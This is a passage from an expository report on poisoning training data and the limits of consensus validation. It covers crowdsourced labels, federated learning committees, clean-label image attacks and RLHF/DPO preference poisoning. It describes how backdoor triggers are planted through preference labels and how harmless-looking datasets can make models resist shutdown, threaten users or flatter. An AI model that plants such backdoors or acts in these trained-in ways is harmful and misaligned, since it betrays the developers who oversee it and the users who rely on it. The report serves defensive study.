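The attack planned for majority voting hardly affected Dawid-Skene, but the one planned for Dawid-Skene considerably damaged both methods. An attacker who doesn't know which method the requester uses should therefore assume that it weights workers by reliability, as Dawid-Skene does.

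The second column understates the effort the attack required, because each fake worker could label half of the items. With that allowance, 2.8% of the workers on the product task could supply 45% of the labels (the third column is calculated from the same allowance). The average honest worker on that task labelled 142 pairs, and each fake worker about 4,200. A limit on labels per account would have forced the attacker to use many more accounts, and the difficulty of obtaining them would depend on the platform's identity checks.

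Keeping honest workers' answers secret also helps. When the fake workers could see the honest answers to only 30% of the items, and labelled only those, the attack changed fewer than 2% of correct labels to wrong ones on every dataset. Secrecy may not explain the whole result, because the fake workers also labelled fewer items in that test, but hiding answers until voting closes takes a requester very little effort.

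In some tasks, workers give a number instead of a category. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on 700 texts whose emotional content 38 workers had rated from −100 to 100. With 10% of workers malicious, the attack produced an average error of 93.69 on the targeted texts, measured as a squared distance, so the typical rating moved by about ten points on the 200-point scale.

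Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts an item's ratings by size, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages, so a few extreme ratings have little effect. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the error. Removing workers reduced it more, but the requester has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. This defence might also remove an honest expert who disagrees with the crowd. When 30% of the sources in a set of temperature forecasts were malicious, the median defence still left a typical error of nearly four degrees. It would also add little to a vote on whether to admit a document, because the median of yes-or-no votes is the majority.

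### Test questions and track records

Requesters often mix in questions whose answers they already know, and drop workers who fail them. Chen and colleagues gave ten such questions to workers on each of their four datasets, including two fake workers who followed the attack. On two datasets, the fake workers scored 87% and 91% on average, against 80% and 79% for the honest workers. On the other two, the fake workers scored about 75%, against 84% for the honest workers.

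Even that gap is hard to use with only ten questions. A pass mark of eight would reject 47% of workers who are right 75% of the time and 21% of those who are right 84% of the time. More questions would separate the two groups better but would still not catch workers who lie only about the attacker's own submissions.

A worker's reputation on the platform can be even less informative. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, hired Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, but several prolific ones labelled posts without reading them. Dishonest workers can keep high ratings because many requesters are reluctant to reject bad work, fearing that workers will retaliate on review sites. The researchers compared each worker's labels with the majority of the seven other people who had labelled the same post, and removed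 anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time. This catches some careless workers, but a person choosing at random among three labels would agree about a third of the time and usually pass, and a disguised worker would pass easily.

### Poisoned preferences

Developers of language models use a similar kind of labelling to teach a model how to behave. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

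Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that a malicious rater could use this feedback to plant a backdoor, a secret trigger word that makes the model comply with harmful requests. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists their work among many experiments that confirm the general weakness.

Later estimates of how much poison an attack needs vary widely, mostly because the attackers had different goals. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels, chosen carefully, was enough to manipulate a model. Random errors do much less harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random in a public dataset. Halving the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required corrupting about 16% of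 the labels for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one. A developer who tests a pipeline with random errors may therefore greatly overestimate its robustness to an attacker.

Theoretical results also depend on how the attacker changes the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them, and a 2026 method that misleads training by flipping a small, well-chosen subset of existing ones. A flip does more damage than an addition because it also removes a correct label. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a comparison's effect on the final model is indirect and hard to predict, which makes tampering with comparisons harder than tampering with numerical rewards.

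A second rater might well catch a label that ranks dangerous instructions above a refusal, but other poisoned labels look like ordinary preferences. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises one such attack, RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator flipped labels so that the model learned to write longer answers, with little effect on its other behaviour. An honest annotator who likes detail could have made each of those choices.

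Raters who don't intend to poison the data may still vote strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who understand how a developer combines their answers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because an exaggerated answer may pull the model closer to what they want.

Manipulation is possible even when every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated an organiser who decides who judges which item. They used recorded judgments from 104 people on the safety of chatbot responses. Each person judged three responses, three people judged each response, and the mix of genders for each response was fixed. The organiser used people's past judgments to send each response to those most likely to call it unsafe. A model trained on the results flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16%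 when the assignments ignored past judgments. On another split of the same data, the rate rose only from zero to 5%.

The capture formula would give a risk of zero here because no validator is dishonest, but it applies only if nobody can steer the assignments. In a second experiment, with ratings of road hazards, Liu and colleagues reduced the organiser's influence by setting some assignments with a rule that didn't depend on anyone's judgments. A voting scheme could go further and draw every committee at random, using a process outsiders can check.

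### The price of a strict quorum

Steering by assignment works because honest people disagree, and the same disagreement means that requiring near-unanimity takes many more judgments. Suppose three quarters of honest raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and seven of them vote. At least four will choose A in 93% of cases, at least five in 76%, and all seven in only 13%. Seven people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so a developer could collect 100,000 such comparisons from 700,000 judgments. Under a unanimity rule, the developer would discard most comparisons and need about 5.2 million judgments.

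The comparisons that pass a strict quorum would also be unrepresentative. Real comparisons range from obvious to evenly split, and a strict quorum discards mainly those on which people's values differ. Filters designed to remove corrupted labels have a related problem. *PrefMoE* (2026) compared several ways of learning from preferences, increasing the number of annotators while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. A method with a filter for corrupted labels got notably worse as annotators were added, because the filter gave little protection against real differences in what they wanted.

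How much agreement a developer can reasonably require depends on the question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI models judged 2,400 responses to legal questions. They agreed 99.9% of the time on the type of response, such as whether the system had answered at all. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. Requiring all four models to agree would therefore discard almost no labels for the first question but many for the second. An attacker who can choose where to hide poison would presumably target questions on which the developer has to accept a divided vote.

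## Experiments with committee votes in federated learning

Unlike crowd workers, who can look at a photograph before voting on its label, validators in federated learning cannot see the data. It stays with the participants, so validators judge model updates.

### One round of training

At the start of a round, every participant receives the current model, trains it on private data and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. A central server averages these updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and adds the average to the model for the next round. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, identify this procedure, federated averaging, as the most common way to combine updates.

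If 20 hospitals' updates have equal weight, each hospital contributes a twentieth of the change to the model. A dishonest hospital can gain more influence by exaggerating its update or by claiming to have more records than it does. Several designs therefore replace the server with a committee that decides which updates to include, and record its decisions on a blockchain.

### A committee that chooses its successors

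In BFLC, the scheme Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, committee members do not train during their round. They test each update on their own data and report the model's accuracy as a score. The median becomes the update's official score, and the participants with the best scores form the next committee.

The median protects well against a lying minority. Suppose seven members score an update that would ruin the model. Four honest members measure accuracies of 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%, while three colluders report 95%. The median is 13%, so the lie has almost no effect. If a fourth member joins the colluders, the median becomes 95%.

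Li and colleagues argue that if more than half of the first committee is honest, no malicious participant can ever get a seat, because election requires a high score and only a committee already under malicious control would give them one. This argument covers only participants who send bad updates from the start. Li and colleagues' only answer to attackers who behave well until they hold enough seats is their rule that attackers need to make up about half of all participants. That rule assumes that committee members are chosen at random. An attacker might not have to wait, since an update containing a backdoor can pass an accuracy test.

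The BFLC experiment simulated 900 devices learning to recognise handwritten characters. Without an attack, accuracy was only slightly lower with the committee (89.3% to 90.0%) than with plain averaging (90.0% to 90.4%). In the attack, 90 devices took part in each round, and 18 of them formed the next committee. Malicious devices added random noise to their updates, and colluding committee members gave those updates scores of 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a much higher share of malicious devices than plain averaging or taking the median of the updates.

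This supports the use of median scores, but an accuracy test easily detects random noise because noise makes the model worse on everyone's data. The malicious devices did not behave well first to win committee seats, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an honest first committee keeps out attackers who do.

### Committing before seeing the other updates

Nobody can check a BFLC member's score, because it depends on private data. *PoCQ* presents Proof of Contribution Quality, a system in which validators publish measurements that others can repeat.

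Each participant first signs and publishes a hash of its update and a short summary. The summary gives the size of the change in each of the model's weight matrices, which hold its parameters. The test model had about 1.66 million parameters in four matrices, so the summary was four numbers. Participants reveal their updates to their validators only after the ledger has closed to new hashes. This order, called commit-then-reveal, prevents anyone from adjusting an update after seeing the others. It also exposes exact copies, since they have the same hash.

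A network can protect votes in the same way. Each validator publishes a hash of its vote combined with a secret random number, then reveals the vote and the number once everyone has published a hash. Without the random number, anyone could compute the hashes of "approve" and "reject" and see which one matched. This stops validators from copying each other's votes, but colluders can still agree on their votes beforehand. PoCQ applies this procedure only to the updates.

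*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) uses the same order for a mathematical check, drawing the check's random numbers after participants have committed. Anyone who has tampered with an update would have to guess those numbers, with a chance of success of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. But this figure is for malformed updates, and an update computed correctly from poisoned records would presumably pass.

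PoCQ assigns four to six validators to each participant, using the hash of the previous block. Anyone can reproduce the assignment, and participants cannot choose their own validators. (Whoever assembles a block may have some influence over its hash, so manipulation is not completely impossible.) Each validator then compares the update with the others it holds, including its own:

- **Magnitude:** for each matrix, the validator divides the size of the change by the median size among the other updates. It flags ratios above 2.5 or below 0.1, and the update fails if at least two of the four matrices have flags.
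- **Direction:** the validator calculates the cosine similarity between the update and the median of the others. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The update fails below −0.1, so an honest participant with unusual data can pass even if its update has nothing in common with the rest.

Validators publish their votes with these measurements, and an update enters the average if it gets more than half the votes, weighted by the validators' reputations. These tests took 125 milliseconds per validator per round, compared with 1,530 for VBFL, an earlier design in which validators retrain the model they are judging.

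The penalties depend on the evidence. If the ledger proves that a participant broke the rules, for example by copying an update or publishing a vote that contradicts its own measurements, the network expels it permanently. A participant whose updates repeatedly fail the tests may just have unusual data, so the network suspends it for 5 rounds, then 10, 20 and 40 if the problem continues.

Anyone can recompute the magnitude test from the public summaries. The direction test requires the updates themselves, which a participant can demand only from a validator that voted against the participant's own update. If a validator reports a false direction to help an accomplice's poisoned update pass, the accomplice will not complain, so the procedure protects honest participants from unfair rejection better than it protects the model from dishonest approval.

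### Which attacks the tests caught

The PoCQ paper simulated 20 participants, four of them malicious, training a model for 50 rounds to classify images of colon tissue. The participants' data had different mixes of tissue types. In the table, accuracy is the average over the last ten rounds.

| Attack | What malicious participants sent | Malicious updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with PoCQ |
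|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.5% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gaussian noise | Their own update plus random noise | 93.0% | 0.3% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Sign flip | Their own update reversed | 91.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Fang | An update optimised against an assumed defence | 7.5% | 4.6% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Min-Max | An update within the spread of the honest ones | 5.0% | 0.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
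| LIE ("a little is enough") | The honest average with a small shift | 0.0% | 0.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% |

The magnitude test caught the noise and the direction test caught the reversed updates. Neither test worked well against attackers who designed their updates to look normal. The LIE updates were even closer to the median direction than the honest ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 compared with 0.23.

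The researchers let the last three kinds of attacker see every honest update from the current round. Commit-then-reveal would prevent this, so PoCQ might do better in practice. These attacks did little damage with only four attackers. But none of the five attacks planted a backdoor, and accuracy is a poor measure of the harm a backdoor does.

When the researchers reduced the noise to half its strength or less, PoCQ excluded only 2% to 13% of the malicious updates. They argue that such weak attacks leave little to defend against, but accuracy in those runs was between 74.6% and 76.3%, so the noise may have lowered it by one to three percentage points.

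### When validators lie

In another set of runs, three, six or nine of the 20 participants voted against every update they judged. PoCQ expelled all of them and no honest participants, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%. Even nine dishonest voters could not protect each other, because their own published measurements were the evidence against them.

These liars were fairly easy to catch because their votes contradicted those measurements. A more careful liar could publish a false direction to match the vote, and the wronged participant would then have to challenge it. The experiments also didn't include validators who approved their accomplices' poisoned updates, a kind of collusion more relevant to an attacker trying to get such updates accepted.

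Expelling lying validators can give the remaining attackers more influence. In a run with six lying validators and four participants using the Fang attack, PoCQ expelled all six validators but none of the Fang attackers. It also suspended four honest participants. The Fang attackers then made up four of the ten active participants, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

PoCQ fails completely once half of the network consists of attackers who push in the same direction. Accuracy was 77.6% when eight of 20 participants reversed their updates, but fell to 13.2% when ten did. With ten attackers, the system excluded 96% of honest updates because the median pointed in the attackers' direction. Larger committees did not help because they were drawn from the same population. Random noise was much less dangerous. Even with 11 participants sending it, accuracy was 73.1%, because each attacker's noise was different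 and could not establish a false norm.

PoCQ caught all four participants who submitted exact copies of a neighbour's update, but none who altered the copies slightly. The altered copies barely affected accuracy, but they let participants claim credit for training they had not done.

All these results assume a fixed number of participants with registered cryptographic keys. In an open network, where Douceur's argument applies, an expelled validator could return under a new key, and Sybil identities could make up half the participants.

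### Fake participants who resemble each other

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence that tries to limit the influence of Sybils, or fake identities, without counting them. The paper first shows how few Sybils an attack might need. Ten honest participants each had images of a different handwritten digit. When one malicious participant labelled 1s as 7s, the resulting model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two such participants, it misread 96.2%. The honest participants offered little protection because only one of them had any images of 1s. An honest majority may therefore not be enough if few honest participants have data on the class the attacker targets.

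FoolsGold assumes that Sybil identities working towards the same goal will send more similar updates than honest participants do. A central server adds up each participant's updates over time and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. In simplified form, it then gives participant i the weight

weight of i = 1 − highest similarity between i and any other participant

If two Sybil identities have a similarity of 0.95, each gets a weight of 0.05, while an honest participant whose highest similarity is 0.2 gets 0.8. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes low weights further towards zero so that many Sybil identities cannot have a large combined influence. It also reduces the penalty for honest participants who resemble a Sybil identity.

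Fung and colleagues tested the defense with 990 Sybil identities against ten honest participants, and it prevented the attack while keeping accuracy high. A majority vote would have failed because the Sybils far outnumbered the honest participants. In tests with five Sybil identities, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time even when all participants had similar mixtures of data.

FoolsGold performs worst against a single attacker, because no other attacker is sending similar updates. Sybil identities can also evade it by sending poisoned updates less often, which makes their updates less similar. In one setting, this required at least ten Sybil identities for each honest participant with relevant data, whereas without FoolsGold the attacker needed only to outnumber those participants.

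In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer attack in which each malicious participant generates poisoned images for its own Sybil identities. They simulated 50 original participants, 20 of them malicious, and each malicious one added five Sybil identities, so the attacker controlled 120 of 150 participants. When participants had very different data, the attack success rate was 92.4% for handwritten digits, 80.4% for pictures of clothing and 63.7% for colour photographs. These results are for an unprotected system, which used plain averaging with no defence. FoolsGold might detect the Sybil identities because they have a common goal, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

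### Averages that limit extreme updates

A server can also reduce the effect of bad updates without voting on them. For each parameter, it can take the median change, or discard the highest and lowest changes and average the rest (the trimmed mean). Another rule, Krum, uses only the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

The PoCQ experiments tested Krum, the trimmed mean and the median on tissue images. Each rule received every update, and Krum and the trimmed mean also received the number of attackers. When participants had different data, accuracy over the five attacks and a run without one averaged 74.0% for the trimmed mean, 72.5% for the median and 46.0% for Krum. Plain averaging did better than all three, at 74.9%, and PoCQ reached 76.8%. Krum did badly even without an attack, because no single participant's data represented the whole. When all participants had similar data, the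 trimmed mean, the median, plain averaging and PoCQ were within about one percentage point of each other.

These rules are simpler than voting and never expel anyone, so a mistake in one round does not shut an honest participant out of the next. But attackers can also return every round. The rules also need a central party to see all the updates, which committee schemes try to avoid.

### Honest participants with unusual data

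A hospital that treats mainly children or patients with a rare disease will send updates that differ from those of other hospitals, even if all its records are correct. Validators can easily mistake this for an attack. The next table compares PoCQ with VBFL and another earlier design, LBFL, which also tests updates by retraining. The first two columns combine five runs, one for each attack, and each run had four malicious and 16 honest participants.

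| System | Malicious participants excluded at least once | Honest participants excluded at least once | Honest updates rejected when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.5% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 10.4% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 80.8% |

VBFL and LBFL caught more attackers but excluded far more honest participants. Their validators compare each update with a model trained on their own data, so a participant with different patients may score badly. Almost no honest updates would have passed at the settings the designers recommended, so the PoCQ researchers used more lenient settings. Even then, LBFL was only 71.0% accurate with no attackers present, compared with 77.6% for plain averaging. That drop of 6.6 percentage points is about two thirds of the drop that the most harmful attack in the earlier table caused in an undefended model.

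PoCQ rarely excludes honest participants, partly because it is tolerant, but that tolerance also lets through malicious updates that stay within the normal range. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues likewise note that attackers can exploit differences between participants' data. By contrast, FoolsGold penalises participants whose updates are too similar. In a test with network intrusion records, it penalised an honest participant for apparently colluding with the attacker. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that discards the most distant updates and averages the rest, removed honest participants because their updates varied more than those of the Sybil identities.

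Penalizing a group for its combined result can punish honest participants whose own updates are fine. Dong, Wang and colleagues (*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, 2023) simulated 50 participants training a model to predict loan defaults. In each round, five randomly chosen participants submitted updates and the other 45 voted on the combined result. If most voted against it, all five lost part of their deposits. If 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, an honest participant has an 89% chance of being grouped with at least one of them. If only five are malicious, the chance is 36%. The voters do not reject every such group. However, Dong and colleagues found that when many participants were malicious, larger penalties could also drive honest ones out of the system sooner.

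### Results that assume honest voters

Some positive results depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the voters. Qu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Aware Data Sharing For Edge Intelligence*, simulated an attacker who tried to poison 20% of a shared set of health data. In communities of more than 30 users, the error in the blockchain version fell to zero, and they concluded the attack was "totally mitigated".

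They explain that an attacker would need more than half of the users to agree to a false change, and that a sufficiently large community will usually have an honest majority. If honest users also recognise every false record, the attack must fail. The simulation relies on these assumptions and does not test whether they are realistic. A doctor in another hospital may be unable to tell that someone has altered a patient's blood pressure reading. If the attacker can register fake users, a community of 300 is not necessarily safer than one of 30.

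Dong and colleagues made a similar assumption in their main experiment, where malicious participants submitted harmful updates but voted honestly on them. With 40% of participants malicious, their system reached an accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 70.9% for plain averaging under attack and 97.5% without an attack. The researchers justified the assumption of honest voting with a proof that dishonest voting loses money on average. The proof treats every share of dishonest voters, from none to all, as equally likely, and assumes that attackers care about their deposits. An attacker who knows that their side has a majority would earn money by lying, and one who wants to damage the model might accept a loss.

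Dishonest votes could have changed the results. If two of the 20 malicious participants submit updates, the other 18 can vote. If only five of the 27 honest voters then miss the damage, the malicious participants win by 23 votes to 22. Dong and colleagues tested dishonest voters separately, in a simulation where all the updates were honest, and the dishonest voters lost their deposits within about 40 rounds. They did not test the combination an attacker would want, in which some participants submit poisoned updates and others approve them.

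It is reasonable to assume an honest majority if a scheme has some way of securing one, and many security proofs state the assumption openly. For example, *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) bounds the effect of collusion provided that honest members hold more than two thirds of a committee's stake. But honest members may still fail to recognise poison.

In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), participants use encrypted votes to choose a shared "judge", a program that looks for unusual patterns in how an update behaves on a public dataset. Each participant trains a candidate judge, and the others test it on clean data. A candidate passes if it classifies the data as normal, so one that classifies everything as normal would also pass. All participants then run the chosen judge on every update and accept those that get more than half of the votes. An honest majority can outvote a few participants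 who misreport the judge's results. But since all the honest participants use the same judge, they will all approve any poisoned update that it misses, however many of them vote.

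## Poisoned examples that honest validators accept

Larger committees do not help against poison that every honest member would approve. The share of an attacker's poison that falls into this group, and therefore the common miss rate, depends mostly on whether anything in the poisoned examples looks wrong.

### What a reviewer can see

| Kind of poison | What a careful reviewer can notice | Value of more reviewers |
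|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The text stops making sense | High, because they catch what a hurried colleague overlooks |
| Wrong label | The label doesn't fit the content | High, if their mistakes are independent |
| Plausible false claim | Nothing, unless the reviewer knows the subject or looks it up | Low, and negative if most people believe the claim |
| Clean-label example | Nothing, because content and label both look correct | None |
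| Data harmful only in combination | Nothing in any single item | None, while reviewers judge items separately |

A careful reviewer would notice the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents, and would notice wrong labels too. If each reviewer spots 80% of wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, a majority of seven reviewers will spot about 97%.

Majority voting can be less reliable than a single reviewer when a false claim is widely believed. Suppose that only 30% of honest reviewers know that a medical claim is false and the rest approve it. A single reviewer rejects it 30% of the time, a committee of seven 12.6% of the time and a committee of 21 only 2.6% of the time, because the reviewers who know it is false are usually outvoted. Letting any one member refer a document to a specialist would be more effective, since at least one of seven reviewers would object to the claim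 92% of the time. This would mean more work for the specialists, who would also see 13% of good documents if each reviewer wrongly objected to 2% of them.

### Correctly labelled pictures that mislead a model

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how a correctly labelled picture can poison a model. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws a boundary between the categories. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog in ways people would hardly notice, giving it almost the same features as one particular photograph of a fish. A reviewer would rightly label the altered picture "dog". When a developer retrains the last layer with this picture included, the boundary moves to put it among the dogs, and the model then classifies the fish as a dog too.

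In 1,099 trials, each aimed at a different picture of a dog or a fish, the attack succeeded every time with one altered image among about 1,800. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The attack always succeeded partly because only the last layer was being trained, and it had more parameters than there were training images, so it could fit all of them exactly. When the researchers retrained every layer, a single image failed because the earlier layers learned to tell it apart from the target. With 50 images, each containing a faint copy of the target, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

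The method works much less well on models trained from scratch, with success rates of 0% to 3% in a later benchmark. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presented a stronger attack for this case. Its altered pictures push the model during training in nearly the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, slightly changing 0.05% of the pictures made the model put the target in the attacker's chosen category 80% of the time. On the benchmark, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against the type of model used to prepare the poison, but only 8% of the time against one of the other types.

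Automatic checks did not help much either. Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing because the model's features for the poisoned pictures resembled those for clean ones. Geiping and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example during training. On a smaller set of pictures, using it to reduce the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

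These attacks change a model's answer about one picture chosen in advance, a narrower goal than a backdoor's. In newer work on text, *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filters that caught every example with a visible trigger caught less than 6% of a subtler poison, even when an AI judge knew exactly what to look for. But the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples in the data, not their number. If this is true more widely, adding trusted data could protect a model from such poison better than adding reviewers.

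### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also carry a trait unrelated to its content, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiments. Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, so a reviewer would have seen nothing else in the data. After training on these answers, a second model, the student, named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

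The effect is fragile. Researchers often train only a small add-on to a model to save computing power, but when Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals, the effect disappeared if they trained all of the student's parameters instead. It also depended on the instructions before each question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out. The figure before training was 8.9%.

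Researchers disagree about how closely related the teacher and student models must be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise in small models. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every student in a comparison group. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were affected, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial parameters and were trained on data in a different order, 19% were affected, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The effect also occurred between models with different architectures, and in one small model when the researchers trained all of its parameters.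 So a shared origin is not necessary, but without one the effect through number sequences is usually slight.

Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students were trained on a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of other people's text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. In these experiments, the teacher and student were based on the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when each new model learned from the previous one's output, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly.

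Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and the biased teacher wrote all of the student's new training data. Someone who can slip a few hundred pages into a web crawl has much less influence. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where a developer may buy or download a whole dataset written by another model. Validators could find out which model wrote the dataset and test that model for unwanted traits, as the paraphrase study suggests. Reading the dataset more carefully would not help.

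### Harmless items that do harm together

Some datasets cause problems only when a model learns from all the items together. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that looked more or less like ordinary training material but changed a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. Other datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down or to threaten users.

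The researchers gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning specialists and asked them to pick each one's side effect from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, the 21 specialists who passed an attention check picked an effect that the dataset had. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets had several effects. The best AI model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", an effect that 67% of the datasets had. When the only correct answer was the effect that Ye and colleagues had intended, the AI model scored 57%, the specialists 21% and guessing 12.5%.

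Three AI auditors also examined the whole collection, and for 20% of the datasets all three failed to pick the intended effect, even though they knew there was one and had a list of possible answers. A validator who reads one document from a web crawl has neither advantage and sees only a tiny part of the pattern. However, the effects were often modest and sometimes did not recur when the researchers repeated the training. Still, 72% of the datasets also affected all five other models they tried.

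Leaving examples out can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons between answers, without altering any of them. Training on this selection made models more flattering or more malicious than training on a random selection, even when the models differed from the one that had guided the choice. Dishonest validators might therefore be able to poison a dataset just by rejecting good items. To copy this experiment, they would have to reject almost 97% of submissions, which other people would surely notice, but nobody has established how few rejections would be enough.

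Reviewing such data as a whole would make sense. A developer could train a small model on a candidate dataset and test its behaviour before training a large one on the same data, though the tests might not cover the behaviour that matters. The selection study also presents SALVE, a method that searches for a text description of the hidden trait. SALVE recovered descriptions that reflected the traits in the selected comparisons.

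### When the validators are AI models

AI models can read far more data than people can, and a developer might hope that models from different companies would notice different problems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly choose the same wrong answer:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, by chance |
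|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company agree on wrong answers about two to seven percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so replacing weak validators with strong ones would reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

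Some mistakes are nearly universal among models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample answered wrongly, sometimes with the same answer. Newer models would probably get many of these right, but Kohli's 2026 test of nine judges and Ye and colleagues' work with three auditors also found shared errors.

At the correlation Kohli measured, the second judge adds 0.44 of an independent vote, the third about 0.25 and the tenth about 0.03, though each costs as much to run as the first. A developer would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as looking up claims in a reliable database or asking a human specialist.

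Consensus is particularly weak against plausible false claims when validators share mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A validator that gets a question wrong would presumably approve a document that repeats its false answer. Judging by the HELM figures, a second validator that also gets the question wrong will give the same false answer about 60% of the time.

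An AI validator can also introduce bias. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a biased AI judge could shift another model's preferences just by choosing between sequences of numbers.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

The strongest counterargument is that a defence can limit the effect of poison without recognising it. A developer can divide the data into many parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every answer. A few poisoned examples can then corrupt only a few of the models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves a limit on how many votes a given number of poisoned examples can change.

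A hash of each item's content determines which of k parts it belongs to, so adding an item changes only one part. If training always gives the same result for the same data, only the model trained on that part can change its vote. An attacker who adds r poisoned items can therefore change the votes of at most r models, whatever the items contain.

Suppose that without poison, the winning answer to some question gets A votes and the runner-up gets B. The worst case is that r models switch from the winner to the runner-up, leaving A − r votes against B + r. The winner stays ahead if A − r is greater than B + r, so the answer is safe as long as

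r < (A − B) / 2

A fixed rule breaks ties. Altering an existing item can change two votes, because it amounts to removing one item and adding another.

To tolerate 250 added items, the winner needs a lead of about 500 votes. This requires at least 500 models. With exactly 500, all of them must agree and the tie rule must favour their answer. With 1,000 models and two possible answers, 751 must agree. The attacker's 250 items could then reduce the vote to 501 against 499.

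More models provide more votes, but each has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi's results show how large the effect of this tradeoff is. The last column gives the number of added or removed items the method can tolerate while still guaranteeing the correct answer for half of the test pictures.

| Task | Models | Training pictures per model | Accuracy without poison | Items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
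| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
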